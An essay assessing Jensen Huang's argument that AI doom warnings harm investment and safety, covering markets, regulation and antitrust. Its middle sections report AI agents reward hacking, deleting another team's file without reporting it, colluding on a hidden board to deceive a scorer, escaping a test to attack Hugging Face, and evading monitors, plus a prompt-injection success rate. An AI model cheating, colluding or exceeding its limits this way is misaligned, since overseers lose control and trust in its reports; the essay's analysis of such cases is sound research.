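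When surveys ask businesses why they don't use AI, they tend to give more ordinary reasons than fear. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024), by Bonney and colleagues at the US Census Bureau, found that businesses without plans to use AI mostly thought it did not apply to what they did. A firm that sees no use for AI has not been put off by warnings of doom, though the survey is old for such a fast-moving subject, and some managers may have given a practical reason rather than admit they were afraid.

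Gil and Huang also gave practical reasons. On No Priors, Gil mentioned an MIT study that found little benefit from most corporate AI projects. He asked whether the companies had reorganised their work or connected AI to their existing tools, and noted that a large company's planning cycle may take a year. Huang added that large enterprises are the slowest to adopt new technology. Neither blamed doomers, although Huang had complained about them minutes earlier.

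### What moves the markets

Share prices react within minutes, so they should reflect fear sooner than annual investment totals do. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a warning about the risk of human extinction from AI, signed by the heads of the leading AI companies. Nvidia's market value passed $1 trillion for the first time that day, as investors were still responding to the company's sales forecast from the week before. They evidently did not see the warning as a reason to sell.

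Investors have been much more sensitive to threats to profits. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, after China's DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model that made investors doubt how many chips the industry would need. By November, investors were worrying about a bubble, and Huang opened his remarks on an earnings call by trying to calm them (Michigan Public's *Here's why concerns about an AI bubble are bigger than ever* (2025)). That worry is nearly the opposite of Huang's complaint, since people who fear a bubble think too much money has gone into AI.

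An alarming forecast about jobs appeared to move the market in February 2026. Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published an imagined account of 2028 in which AI had put many office workers out of work and damaged the wider economy. Shares in several companies it named, including DoorDash and American Express, fell on the next trading day. Uncertainty about tariffs was also affecting prices, so the forecast may not explain the whole fall. Even if it does, investors were selling companies that AI might hurt, which could make AI companies relatively more attractive.

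The large technology companies did not respond to the warnings of September 2026 by cutting their budgets for that year. In July, the four companies Fitzgerald tracks expected to spend $720 billion to $745 billion in 2026. In late October, they expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion. Meta had raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft had cut its forecast by $5 billion because of delays in receiving capacity from other firms. Companies cannot easily cancel buildings halfway through construction, so plans for 2027 and later would be better evidence of whether the warnings affected spending.

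### Opposition to data centres

Local opposition blocked $18 billion of American data center projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a research project that follows these disputes. Opponents mainly complained about electricity bills, water, noise, property values and the loss of green space.

Those are complaints people might make about any large industrial building. People may be more hostile to AI itself than the complaints suggest, because a planning board can consider noise or water but is unlikely to reject a building over the risk of human extinction. Someone who dislikes AI for other reasons is therefore better off talking about the water supply. Huang's later concern that alarmism was eroding local support is plausible for this reason, and it would be easier to test than his claim about investors. Researchers could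 compare otherwise similar towns and see whether residents who had heard more warnings were more likely to object. Until someone does, higher bills and noise are enough to explain most of the opposition.

### Doom as advertising

Some critics of the industry think doom messaging has the opposite effect to the one Huang describes. Brian Merchant argued in the *Los Angeles Times* in March 2023 that AI companies benefit from apocalyptic warnings because the warnings make their products seem extraordinarily powerful. Investors who believe the warnings may therefore want to invest in the companies.

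The list of best-funded developers fits this theory. CB Insights reports that OpenAI raised $41 billion in 2025, Anthropic $32.5 billion and Musk's xAI $12.8 billion. Altman and Amodei had signed the statement on extinction, and Musk had signed the letter calling for a pause. At the very least, chief executives who have warned about catastrophe can still raise billions of dollars.

This does not show that the warnings raised the money, since all three companies also had capable models and well-known founders. OpenAI raised the most in a year when Altman was telling senators that strict regulation would be disastrous, which the theory would not predict. Showing that warnings help companies raise money would require comparing similar companies that differed in how much they warned, and there are too few frontier developers for that. The theory also doesn't explain why people like Hinton, who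 have no product to advertise, give warnings.

Fear has brought money into AI more directly, by persuading worried people to build it themselves. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was probably impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. Some of its staff later left to found Anthropic, which presented itself as a company focused on safety. Together, the two companies raised $73.5 billion in 2025. Without the fears that led to their founding, other AI companies would probably have received some of that money, but it is far from obvious that the industry would have received more in total.

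## Does faster progress make AI safer?

Even if the warnings had kept money out of AI, that would have hurt safety only if the money would have made AI safer. Huang is confident that it would have. He argued on No Priors that a product is safe first of all because it works as advertised. He said that the industry invested heavily while some people wanted it to slow down, and its models became more accurate and better at doing what people ask. He also argued that cars are safer than they were fifty years ago because they contain better technology, and that as AI gets cheaper, many AIs will be able to monitor each one. On this view, slowing the work delays improvements in safety.

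Even if all of that is true, AI could still become more dangerous, because progress affects more than the rate of failure. The harm AI does is roughly *N* × *r* × *s*, where *N* is the number of tasks people give it, *r* is the share that go wrong, and *s* is the average damage when one does. Huang's evidence is about *r*. But as AI gets cheaper and better, people also give it more tasks, which raises *N*, and trust it with more important work, which raises *s*. If *r* falls to a tenth while *N* grows tenfold and *s* doubles, the total harm doubles. It would be odd to call that safer, though it might be worthwhile, since the benefits may have grown even more.

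### What fast work fixed

Huang is right that AI became more reliable. He credited connecting models to search engines, and "routers" that send a question for further research when a model's answer is uncertain. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model's answers, with web search on, were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than those of GPT-4o, its 2024 model.

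Reasoning models improved less steadily. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 gave false information in 33% of its answers to questions about public figures, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. GPT-5 then made far fewer errors than o3. So a more capable model can be less reliable than the one before it until developers work on the problem.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that developers who chase high test scores end up with models that guess, because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. A newer model answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer about half. Most users would be safer with the newer model, although it scores lower on accuracy.

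The best-known proposal to slow down would also have allowed much of this work to continue. The March 2023 letter called for a six-month pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for developers to spend that time making existing systems more accurate, safe and robust. Connecting a model to a search engine fits that description. Reasoning models needed new training, so a pause might have delayed them, though probably only by months.

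### Unreliability, misuse and unintended aims

Better performance reduces unreliability, and this matters more as AI takes on longer jobs. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.99% per step, it will succeed 99% of the time. Huang said that consumers are delighted with an AI that works 90% of the time, while industrial customers care only about the 10% that fails. Those customers give developers a strong commercial reason to fix unreliability, with or without regulation.

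Progress that makes AI more capable can also make misuse easier. A car that starts 99.999% of the time is just as dependable for a driver who means to hit a crowd, and a model that knows more biology is more useful to somebody making a weapon. Developers try to prevent this by training models to refuse and by blocking dangerous requests. They can strengthen these defences, but a model does not acquire them by becoming better at biology. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, measures how often attempts to get help with biological weapons succeed. The rate was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt were independent, fifty attempts at 2.9% would give a 77% chance of at least one success.

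The people Huang calls doomers worry most about a system that pursues a goal its makers did not intend, or pursues the right goal by means they would have forbidden. Competence can make this worse, because a system that is good at reaching goals is also good at getting past obstacles.

### How often AI agents cheat

Reward hacking is a mild form of the problem that is easy to measure. It means satisfying the test for success without doing the job properly, for example by tampering with the program that keeps score. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Gray Swan tested for it with 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The table gives some of the results.

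| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Some of these results support Huang. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model did better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5) because there were so few scenarios, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for them to explain.

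Greater capability does not seem to have caused the improvement, however. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave various models hacking exercises with rules about what they could attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, with no clear trend as models became more capable. AISI concluded that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, including the training meant to align it with their intentions. It also warned that even if the rate of cheating stays the same, more capable models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and more harmful.

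Newer models are not always better behaved, either, so a company that wants the safer model cannot simply pick the latest one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that an earlier version of the model that later came top of Gray Swan's table carried out forbidden attacks more often than OpenAI's two previous models. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such activity, and all the attacks were simulated. AISI's and Gray Swan's tests measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI fixed the fault between September and November.

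The training that improves the reasoning Huang praised can also teach models to cheat. Developers improve reasoning largely through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, including shortcuts. Anthropic published research in August 2026 on models that had learned to cheat in this way, and Faisal reports that they went on to misbehave more seriously in other situations. Faster work on reasoning can therefore produce cheating along with better reasoning.

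### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, a fault of this kind caused damage outside a laboratory. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, in an environment without internet access. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents then escaped the environment and attacked Hugging Face. They were trying to get the test answers, according to Fortune (2026), and a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

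The breach fits neither of Huang's first two categories of safety, which cover products that fail to work and people who abuse them. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they did not fail at anything they were trying to do. Less skilled agents would have stayed in the test environment. The breach was also far from a world-ending event. Underhill (2026) notes in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and that an internal research model was responsible for most of the activity.

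Huang could defend the principle that safety is performance by saying that an agent performs well only if it stays within its limits. By that definition, OpenAI's agents performed badly. The principle would then be true, but it would no longer be a reason to go fast, because progress in hacking, mathematics or coding would not count as better performance unless control also improved.

Speed also did more direct harm here. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. After the breach, OpenAI tightened security, which it admitted would slow its research, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. If it had taken the same precautions in June, it would have lost some time but probably avoided the breach.

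AI companies' more capable, unreleased models may be harder to control. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that the power of AI was growing faster than people's ability to control it. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*, reported that the sources described models that were difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain even in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep such models for internal use, sell narrower products or stop training stronger ones.

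These accounts are anonymous, no published tests support them, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Still, the sources work with the models, and keeping a product off the market would cost their employers money. If they are right, the newest models are a direct counterexample to Huang's premise, because control got worse as capability improved.

### AIs watching AIs

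Huang expects monitoring by other AIs to solve much of this. Adding monitors helps a lot if their mistakes are independent. If each one misses 10% of harmful actions, three will all miss the same action only once in a thousand times, and a few more will catch nearly everything. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If they all miss the same 2% of harmful actions, adding more copies won't catch those actions.

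Monitoring already works fairly well. AISI can often detect cheating by using a language model to search its records and then checking the results by hand. Simpler methods did worse. Models asked about their own cheating described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI expects that even its better methods may become less effective as models improve.

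Agents that work together can also spread bad behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

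The agents in Vaid's experiments worked together but weren't assigned to guard against cheating, so the experiments don't test Huang's proposal directly. They do suggest that catching a cheat is not enough if other agents can see it. OpenAI's test with 1,200 agents also suggests that a crowd of AIs won't necessarily keep its members honest. Somebody would need to design monitors that are separate from the agents they watch and preferably different from one another.

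### How cars became safer

Huang's comparison with cars is based on a real improvement in safety. In 1966, about 5.5 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By 2024 the figure was about 1.2. Charles Kahane of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts.

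The seat belt shows that an invention may achieve little by itself. Volvo introduced the three-point belt in 1959, and federal rules required belts in new American cars from 1968. Yet in the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven wore one. States began to require their use in 1984, starting with New York, and about nine in ten people in front seats now wear them. General Motors sold some cars with airbags in the 1970s and then stopped, and airbags became universal in new cars only after the government made them compulsory in the 1990s. Much of the benefit of both devices came from laws that some manufacturers had fought.

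Anti-lock brakes, one of Huang's own examples, show that engineers cannot learn all of a safety feature's effects on a test track. Kahane and Jennifer Dang studied years of crash records in 2009 and found that the brakes had reduced non-fatal crashes but had almost no net effect on fatal ones. Fewer cars hit pedestrians or other vehicles on wet roads, but more ran off the road.

Hong reports that in September 2026 Huang used the comparison with cars to argue that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" instead of hypothetical harm. American car regulation did develop roughly that way. Congress passed the main safety law in 1966, when about 50,000 people a year were dying on the roads. Waiting for evidence is defensible when each accident is limited and regulators can learn from it before the next, as they can with most of AI's present faults. But it fails for a disaster that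 nobody could recover from, which is what people who warn about extinction are talking about. So the comparison supports Huang's argument only if he has already shown that such a disaster is not a serious possibility.

### Nvidia's safety platform

On 28 September 2026, Nvidia launched its Open Agent Safety Platform, which is meant to keep AI agents within the authority people have given them, from testing to everyday use. Nvidia argues that safety cannot depend only on a model following instructions, and that agents also need controls outside their own environment that they cannot change or bypass (Abinaya, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners*). Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice-president, said that, from what the company knew, the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach if the leading laboratories had used it early on.

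Huang can fairly cite the platform as evidence for his view. A company saw a danger and within about two months built technology to reduce it, without waiting for a law. If the platform works as Nvidia says, it would be a good example of the investment he wanted in January.

But Nvidia's reasons for building the platform are close to what people warning about AI had been saying. A model that works well may still exceed its authority, so people need a way to stop it that does not rely on its cooperation. Nvidia's own Nemotron 3.5 Super VL model illustrates the need, because when Gray Swan tested whether attackers could take over a model by hiding instructions in material it reads, Faisal reports, they had a success rate of 94.3% against Nemotron within 15 attempts. The platform also came after the breach, and Boitano's claim depends on laboratories having adopted it beforehand. Technology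 can make AI safer, but only if it arrives before the danger and developers use it even when it slows them down, which warnings can help persuade them to do.

### How near is god AI?

Huang's confidence about speed rests partly on his belief that the most dangerous systems are far away. He said in January that no company believed it was anywhere near god AI, and that he saw no researcher with a reasonable ability to create it. Under his definition, the second statement still looks right in December 2026. No public system comes close to mastering everything he included, from human language to proteins and physics, and a system that is weak in one subject doesn't qualify even if it is superb at the others.

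AI has nevertheless come much further in a year than "biblical scales" would suggest. According to Faisal's account of the Axios report, the unreleased systems at Anthropic and OpenAI rapidly improved at reasoning across mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research. Mathematics and cybersecurity are not on Huang's list, so progress there does not bring god AI closer by his definition. Science includes biology, which makes up most of the list, but a system can improve rapidly in biology without mastering it.

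Two founders of Google DeepMind expect a less demanding milestone soon. In 2025, Demis Hassabis expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, to arrive around 2030. He suggests testing whether an AI that knew only the science of 1911 could work out general relativity. Shane Legg has put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at about 50%. His standard is lower than Hassabis's because the system would only have to do the mental work people can typically do.

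Neither forecast contradicts Huang, because a system could pass both tests without understanding proteins or physics supremely well. Both forecasts are also guesses by people whose employer is trying to build AGI. But Huang's claim about what companies believe was doubtful when he made it. Amodei had written in October 2024 that an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, could come as early as 2026. That falls short of god AI, but it is close enough to show that at least one company's chief executive took the prospect seriously.

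A system doesn't have to be a god AI to do damage, as the breach of Hugging Face showed. The kind of AGI Hassabis and Legg expect could do much of the work of AI researchers, so it might also speed up the development of more powerful systems. Huang may be right that god AI is too remote to guide policy next year, but governments would still have to plan for the much less complete systems that could arrive before 2030.

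## Whether warnings produced laws that favour large companies

Governments get much of their advice on AI from the companies building it, and Huang distrusts that advice. He said on No Priors that companies should not ask governments to regulate other companies. He called the intentions of executives who do so "deeply conflicted" and suggested that the result might "suffocate startups", though he also said he could not guess what they had in mind. Their private aims are unknown, but the bills and the positions companies took on them are public. If Huang's suspicion is right, the laws that followed the warnings should burden small companies and spare large ones.

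### Regulatory capture

Most discussions of regulatory capture go back to *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) by the University of Chicago economist George Stigler, although it does not use the phrase. Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share of it, so established companies do better if the government keeps newcomers out. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new major airline to start since 1938.

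Companies can also use the law against a rival product. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station. If it served two or more, and so competed with the train, the limit was 7,000 pounds.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, think some of Stigler's language exaggerated the power of business. Stigler found that states with longer rail journeys, where trucks threatened the railways less, allowed heavier trucks. This fits the theory that industries capture their regulators, but those states may simply have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. Companies fight many new rules and lose, so the theory is a poor guide to how regulation begins, as ProMarket (2021) notes. A rule can also benefit both an industry and the public.

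A rule may protect large companies even if nobody designed it to. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the examples of drug approval, which established firms can afford more easily than small innovators, and the American banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks closed or sold up. Much of the cost of following such rules is fixed. If compliance costs $5 million a year whatever a company's size, a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half of it on compliance, a company with $500 million would spend 1%, and a company with $50 billion would spend 0.01%. Exempting companies with revenue below $500 million would protect the start-up, but a company just above that threshold would still spend about 100 times as large a share of its revenue as the $50 billion company.

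Evidence of capture would have to show who asked for a rule, who pays for it and who gains, and also that the public loses. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, lobbying for a rule that serves the public interest is not capture, even if the company profits.

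### Research on capture in AI policy

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in early 2024, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of the three said that barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model costs a billion dollars. Another thought AI companies did not have this aim because they had not yet commercialised their products, an argument that is much less convincing now.

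A former congressional staffer described a subtler strategy that fits Huang's argument better. A large company may ask the government to require practices it already follows, because this costs the company little and forces competitors to spend money catching up.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) also offers Huang some support. It argues that public anxiety about AI leads to calls for quick legislation, and that lawmakers who know little about the technology then turn to the dominant companies for expertise. Warnings could therefore lead to regulatory capture even if everyone who gave them was sincere.

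Other researchers see the danger in arguments against regulation. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied 100 articles published around the negotiation of the European Union's AI Act and three global AI summits. They found 249 cases that fitted patterns of corporate capture, and the most common patterns included the claim that regulation stifles innovation. Huang's own remarks would probably count by that standard. The standard seems too broad, because an argument for or against a rule can be self-interested and still be right. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies' accusations of capture, and a post on the forum LessWrong, *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, names the tactic of complaining about capture to avoid regulation.

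### California's two bills

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. The bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have required developers to have a written safety protocol, a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million of damage.

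Warnings shaped this bill. Its opening findings mention weapons of mass destruction, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, endorsed it. Employees of leading AI companies also endorsed it in a statement about biological weapons and cyberattacks, quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which is evidence against the claim that it was designed to protect large companies. Elon Musk's xAI supported it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*. Anthropic gave it cautious support after asking for changes, including the removal of a proposed state agency for frontier models. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks* reports that Anthropic justified its support by warning that serious misuse of AI could be one to three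 years away. Anthropic therefore did what Huang describes, using a warning to support rules that would also bind its competitors, though most of those competitors were larger than Anthropic.

Many start-ups did feel threatened by an AI bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) describes a protest letter from Y Combinator, which funds and trains new companies. More than 130 founders signed it. The bill's supporters replied that its thresholds exempted the vast majority of start-ups.

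Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 for a reason almost opposite to Huang's. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025. *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, traces the law to SB 1047 and to the catastrophic harms that "many experts have warned of". The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One cause it lists is a model evading its developer's control, which is very close to what Huang calls science fiction.

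Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a plan for managing such risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. A smaller company that trains a model on the same scale has to report serious incidents and publish a much simpler document, with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. None of these requirements apply to a start-up that trains no models on that scale.

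Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53 and Anthropic supported it, while trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed it. To meet objections, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Industry influence therefore weakened the law and exempted more companies, the outcome most of Wei's experts worried about. Whether this was regulatory capture depends on whether the public needed the stronger version.

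The good outcome for smaller companies fits Stigler's view that they often have more influence in politics than in the market. He cited American oil import quotas, which gave the smallest refineries 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest 3.8%.

SB 53 does fit one part of Huang's suspicion. A press release from Senator Wiener's office says the bill turns voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law, to create "a level playing field". This is the strategy the former congressional staffer described. Anthropic already published safety policies, so the law cost it relatively little and gave it some assurance that rivals could not save money by skipping the work. But the strategy would mainly hurt other very large companies with weaker safety practices. The public may also gain, because a company under pressure can drop a voluntary commitment more easily than a legal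 duty.

### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York is one of two other states that have followed a similar pattern. Hinton and Bengio backed its RAISE Act, so people who warn about catastrophe contributed to that law too. In June 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised an early version, saying its fines could be a risk to smaller companies. His criticism fits poorly with Huang's account, because a leading developer of the kind Huang suspects was making Huang's own argument. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December.

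New York's RAISE Act requires only companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. An audit costs more than publishing a plan, but this cost also falls on the largest companies. SB 315 shares the California and New York laws' concern with frontier models, which suggests that the same warnings influenced it, at least indirectly.

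| Bill | Where the main duties start | Outside audits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Models costing over $100 million to train | Yearly from 2026 | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers with revenue over $500 million | None | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Developers with revenue over $500 million | None | Takes effect in January 2027 |
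| SB 315 (Illinois) | Large frontier developers | Yearly from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Anthropic has promoted its own bill in Congress as well as supporting other people's. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft that the company had been circulating there. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that the draft would not require the people who evaluate models to have a licence, and would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

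Anthropic's draft deserves suspicion because the company was writing its own regulation, and of these measures it is the closest to a rule that an industry tried to obtain for itself. But a company trying to keep rivals out would be unlikely to make it so difficult for the government to block their models. If the draft unfairly benefited Anthropic, it did so by regulating the company too lightly.

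The best example of what Huang fears is the licensing agency that Sam Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023. It would have resembled the airline board Stigler described, which decided who could enter the business. According to Fortune (2024), many people were suspicious of Altman's plea. Congress did not create the agency, and Altman later turned against the idea.

### Open-weight models

A law that exempts start-ups might still raise their costs. Many build their products by adapting open-weight models that larger companies give away, and they would have to spend more if those companies stopped. Huang may have had this in mind, because earlier in the No Priors interview he said that start-ups would be "challenged" without open source and that some century-old industrial and health-care companies would be "suffocated".

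SB 1047 gave this worry some basis. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care that copies of their models did not cause a catastrophe, including copies that somebody else had combined with other software. A company that has published its model's weights cannot see how people use the model or cut them off, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. The Markup reports that Meta argued developers would release less because they feared responsibility for everything other people did with their work. By then, people had downloaded Meta's Llama models more than 300 million times.

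The bill was less drastic than some of its critics implied. Its shutdown requirement covered only the copies of a model that the developer controlled, and a company that adapted someone else's model took on a developer's duties only if the adaptation cost more than $10 million. Most start-ups would have had no new paperwork. The bill could still have affected them by making Meta more reluctant to release models, but nobody can say how reluctant Meta would have become, since the bill never became law.

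SB 53 largely avoids the problem. It requires the same documents whether a developer publishes its weights or sells access to the model, and its provisions on securing weights apply only to unreleased ones. It also contains no general ban on releasing a risky model. A large developer's published risk assessment might still make an open release look reckless, but the public would then have learned something useful from it.

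Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-founder of the software company Databricks, said in 2024 that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open-source models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed, but Chinese models gained ground anyway. By the time of the No Priors interview, Elad Gil was describing them as among the highest-scoring open models. The law might have made the American position worse, but American developers evidently had other reasons for keeping their best models closed.

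### The antitrust waiver and the lawsuit

Huang's charge that the leading AI companies want to be "relieved of the laws we do have" is better supported than his remark about start-ups. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because customers then pay more or get less. Companies could break that law by agreeing to delay their next models, even for safety. Dario Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies talk to one another about safety.

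On 18 September 2026, people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Altman held that work on safety did not need to wait for a waiver. This is some evidence against a common plan, because the heads of two of the accused companies disagreed about whether they needed permission.

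The lawsuit shows that customers could lose from a slowdown, but it does not yet show that the companies agreed to one. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint needs more than evidence that competitors acted alike, because they may have made the same decision independently. Chief executives who say publicly that AI is moving too fast may simply believe it. Private messages about delaying particular products would be far better evidence.

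Companies are also free to ask for laws that hurt their rivals. The Supreme Court settled this in 1961, in a case similar to those in Stigler's paper. Railways had run a publicity campaign for laws against long-distance trucks, and truckers sued them under antitrust law. The court sided with the railways, even though they had wanted to damage their competitors. Huang's rule that companies should not seek regulation of other companies is therefore an ethical principle that American law does not enforce.

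A waiver could save large companies money, since each would feel less pressure to train the next model quickly. But if only the leaders slowed down, everyone behind them would have a chance to catch up, including start-ups and the makers of open-weight models, so a voluntary pause is a poor way to keep newcomers out. The danger to competition would be much greater if the government also imposed the pause on everybody else, because that could keep the current leaders ahead. Amodei's wider proposals, which Hong summarises as independent evaluators, common safety standards and international cooperation, might have the same effect, depending on where the thresholds were set.

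Huang is right that an antitrust waiver would exempt companies from an existing law, and to be wary of it. For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption, and most opposed it. They welcomed guidance from regulators instead, which might tell companies what they can safely discuss without exempting them from the law.

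Huang was wrong, though, that the companies were "actually not asking for more laws". Anthropic had supported SB 53 a year earlier and was circulating its own bill within weeks. His complaint fits the part of that bill that overrides state laws better than it fits the waiver. But TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* reports that Huang has also told Washington that state AI laws are harmful.

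### Huang's alternative

On 2 September 2026, at a meeting of the G20 group of large economies in North Carolina, Huang urged governments to deal with real problems rather than write rules about "theoretical harms", according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on theoretical harms*. He said the worst outcome for a country would be to miss out on AI. The US government took a similar line at the meeting, promoting non-binding "Carolina Principles" under which policymakers should avoid creating new regulatory bodies (Benzinga's *US to Tell G20*, 2026). Later that month Huang told CBS that companies should answer to existing laws before anyone wrote new ones for AI.

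One advantage of relying on existing law is that laws against fraud, hacking and negligence already apply to companies of every size, so there is no size threshold to lobby over. Another is that courts can judge what happened instead of predicting what a future model might do. Companies can still capture existing law, however. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, says that large technology firms have often turned existing regulatory structures to their advantage instead of seeking new ones.

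The larger difficulty is that existing law mostly applies after somebody has been hurt. The prospect of paying damages can make a company careful, but only up to the amount it can pay. If an accident has probability *p* and would cause damage *D*, a company with assets *A* expects to pay at most *p* × *A* whenever *D* is greater than *A*. A company worth $100 billion that risks $1 trillion of damage therefore has a financial reason to prevent only a tenth of the expected harm. The legal scholar Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. It hardly matters for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but it could matter a great deal for the disasters in SB 53's definition.

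Later, in September, Huang himself told Ezra Klein that he supported outside safety auditors for AI labs, which also goes beyond what existing law requires. California had removed audits from SB 53 to satisfy the bill's opponents, and the first American state law to mandate them will require them only from 2028.

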